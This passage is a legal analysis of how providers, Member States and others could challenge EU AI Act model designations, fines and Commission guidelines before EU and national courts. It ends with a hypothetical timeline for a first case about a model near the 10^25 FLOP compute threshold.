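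If such a challenge is admissible, *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016) shows how it could succeed. The Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire to a cement company because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely for anyone to judge whether the Commission needed the answers. Under *Orkem* (1989), the Commission can't force a company to admit an infringement. For example, the Commission can ask how many tokens a company generated, but not why the company "broke" Article 52. In most cases answering is cheaper than litigating, and the provider can state in its answer that it disputes the Commission's reading.

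A competitor or customer has a harder time challenging a decision addressed to someone else, because it must show that the decision concerns it directly and individually. A company that builds on another's model is better placed because it can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). If its complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company before closing them, which would help the company argue that it may challenge the closure. Member States, Parliament and the Council don't have to show any particular interest to bring a challenge.

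### Challenging the guidelines directly

Even a Member State can't have guidelines annulled if they aren't binding. In 2014 the Commission recommended how countries should protect consumers who gamble online. Belgium thought the Commission had no power to do this and asked the General Court to annul the recommendation. The General Court refused to hear the case, and in *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018) the Court of Justice agreed.

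The Court considers a text's title, but a recommendation is still open to challenge if its content, its context and the institution's powers show that it was meant to bind. Belgium's challenge failed because the Commission had mostly used optional language and had stated that the text imposed no obligations. Some language versions used stronger words in places, but not enough to outweigh the rest.

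The AI guidelines would very probably pass the same test. The Commission states in paragraph 9 that they don't bind providers, and it mostly writes "should". The statement that non-signatories "will have to report" their measures is one of the few that read like an order. A challenge to the November 2025 text would come too late, though a revised version would start a new two-month period for anything it changed. Companies would also have to show that a general text concerns them directly.

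A provider can still challenge the guidelines indirectly under Article 277 TFEU, which lets a company contesting a decision argue that a general measure behind it is unlawful, even after the deadline for challenging that measure has passed. In *LR AF 1998* (T-23/99, 2002), a pipe cartel case, the court allowed this argument against the Commission's fining guidelines because the Commission had used them to calculate the fine. So a provider whose designation rests on the compute annex can argue that the annex belonged in a delegated act, as TikTok argued about the fee method. If the Commission relies only on the Act, the argument fails because the guidelines have no link to the decision.

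### References from national courts

Under Article 267 TFEU, a national court can ask the Court of Justice what an EU measure means or whether it is valid. A national court whose judgment cannot be appealed must normally ask. The measure doesn't have to be binding, so this route is the best way to get a ruling on the guidelines themselves.

*Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19, 2021), usually called *FBF*, shows how it works. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor products for consumers, and the French supervisor announced that it would apply them. A federation of French banks challenged that announcement before France's highest administrative court, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers. The French court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

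The Court of Justice held that the guidelines weren't binding, so nobody could have sought their annulment under Article 263, but that it could examine their validity at the request of a national court. It held that this review must be strict, because otherwise an agency could use soft law to extend powers that the legislators had carefully limited. It then found that the guidelines fell within the agency's mandate and upheld them.

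The strict review established in *FBF* would help someone who thinks that parts of the AI guidelines add to the Act, but the outcome would depend on the Commission's mandate. The Court would ask whether Article 96 covers a rule such as the one-third limit for modified models. The Commission would answer that its mandate to issue guidelines on "practical implementation" is broader than the European Banking Authority's, and that the Treaty already makes it responsible for applying EU law.

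Getting such a case before a national judge is harder, because only the Commission enforces Chapter V, whereas *FBF* began with a national supervisor. The most likely source is a contract dispute. Suppose a Dutch software company promises a customer that the model in its product has no systemic risk, and the customer refuses to pay because it believes the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If the answer depends on whether discarded samples count, the Dutch court could refer that question. It could also ask whether paragraph 117 is valid, but it would seldom need to, because it can interpret the Act itself and ignore the non-binding paragraph.

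Under *Foto-Frost* (1987), a national court can't declare an EU measure invalid and has to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Under *TWD* (1994), a company that could clearly have challenged a decision before the General Court but let the deadline pass can't contest it later in a national court. A provider that receives a designation therefore risks losing the chance to challenge it if it waits for a contract dispute.

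### How closely the judges look

Judges decide for themselves what the law means. They defer more on complex technical or economic assessments, where they mainly look for manifest errors. In *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that even then judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and supports the conclusion.

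A dispute about "high-impact capabilities" can involve questions of law, technical assessment and fact. Whether a model must match the leading models in every field or only in one depends on how Article 3(64) is interpreted, and the Commission's view on that has no special status. The Commission has room for judgement on whether a programming test fairly measured the model's ability, because that is a technical assessment. Judges can check whether someone ran the test with the wrong settings, because that is a question of fact.

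Each side therefore has a reason to describe the dispute differently. In the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, for example, the number of models that qualified depended largely on the choice of reference model. The Commission would call that choice a technical matter, while a provider whose classification depends on it would answer that it follows from the words "most advanced".

The provider has the better argument on the main point. The judges should first decide what "most advanced" means, including the date of the comparison and whether it covers only a few leading models. The Commission can then use its technical judgement to choose among the models that fit. If the Commission could settle the meaning itself, it could widen or narrow the legal definition by picking a different test, and no court would effectively control who must comply with Article 55. The Commission has more room under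 Annex XIII, because it must weigh seven criteria of different kinds. A provider that contests a designation based on those criteria should concentrate on missing evidence and poor reasoning.

Procedure matters more where judges defer on substance. *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991) concerned a Japanese electron microscope that a university wanted to import duty-free. The Commission refused the exemption after experts advised that a European firm made an equivalent. The Court declared the decision invalid, partly because the experts lacked the scientific knowledge to judge equivalence and the university had had no chance to explain its needs. A decision based on advice from the AI Act's scientific panel would be less open to the first objection, because the members' expertise includes measuring compute, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. But if the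 Commission relied on that advice and refused to let the provider respond to it, the panel's expertise would not make the decision valid.

The Court reviews fines most fully, because Article 101(5) gives it "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase them. The judges can set the amount they think right without finding an error in the Commission's calculation, and the Commission's policy on fines doesn't bind them. Increases are rare, but the General Court's predecessor slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemicals company BASF in 2007. This power covers only the amount of the fine, so the judges can't use it to rewrite the Commission's findings about the model.

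### The likeliest first case on classification

The first case on classification will more likely involve a model close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, such as the one in the worked example, because providers of models far above or below it have little reason to dispute how compute is counted. The example model's total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP if the discarded samples count, as the Commission says they do in paragraph 117, and 9.92 × 10^24 if they don't. Suppose the company relies on the lower figure, doesn't notify the Commission, and releases the model in September 2027.

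| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2027 | The AI Office requests the compute records, and the company explains its count |
| April 2028 | The Commission sends a draft designation and preliminary findings |
| September 2028 | It designates the model and fines the company for not notifying |
| November 2028 | The company asks the General Court to annul both decisions |
| Late 2030 | The General Court gives judgment |
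| 2032 or 2033 | The Court of Justice decides an appeal |

These intervals are estimates based on similar cases. Zalando waited a little over two years from its designation to a judgment, and TikTok and Meta waited just under two years from their fee decisions. ByteDance got a judgment ten months after its designation because the General Court used a faster procedure, but its appeal was still pending more than two years later. The company's model would probably be obsolete by the final ruling, but the fine would still matter to the company, and the ruling on how to count would matter to others.

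Nobody disputes the number of tokens or parameters, so the case would depend on whether compute for discarded samples was "used for its training". That is a question of law, which the General Court would decide without deferring to the Commission, and this would be an advantage for the company. The 30% margin wouldn't help, even though the company's figure is less than 5% below the Commission's, because the company left the compute out deliberately.

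The Commission is somewhat more likely to win on the designation, because the word "cumulative" supports counting all generated tokens. But the outcome is far from certain, since recital 111 doesn't mention discarded samples.

The fine is less certain. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), the Court of Justice held that companies can't escape a fine simply because their lawyers told them their conduct was lawful. This company had also read paragraph 117 and knew the Commission disagreed. In its favour, it had a serious argument, kept records and answered the AI Office honestly. A court with unlimited jurisdiction could uphold the designation and still cut the fine sharply.

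If the company won, the Commission might be able to adopt a new designation on different grounds, such as the Annex XIII criteria. If the judges had annulled the fine only because of a procedural mistake, the Commission might also be able to repeat the procedure and impose another, since the limitation period stops running while a case is in court.

The company can test the same point at much lower risk by notifying before training, explaining that it does so only because of paragraph 117, and asking the Commission to confirm that the model is below the threshold. It should also submit any evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because if the Commission rejected those arguments, the company would have a decision to challenge. The Commission could call a reply about the compute count alone a mere opinion. The company would have to meet the Article 55 duties in the meantime,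 but it wouldn't face a fine for failing to notify.
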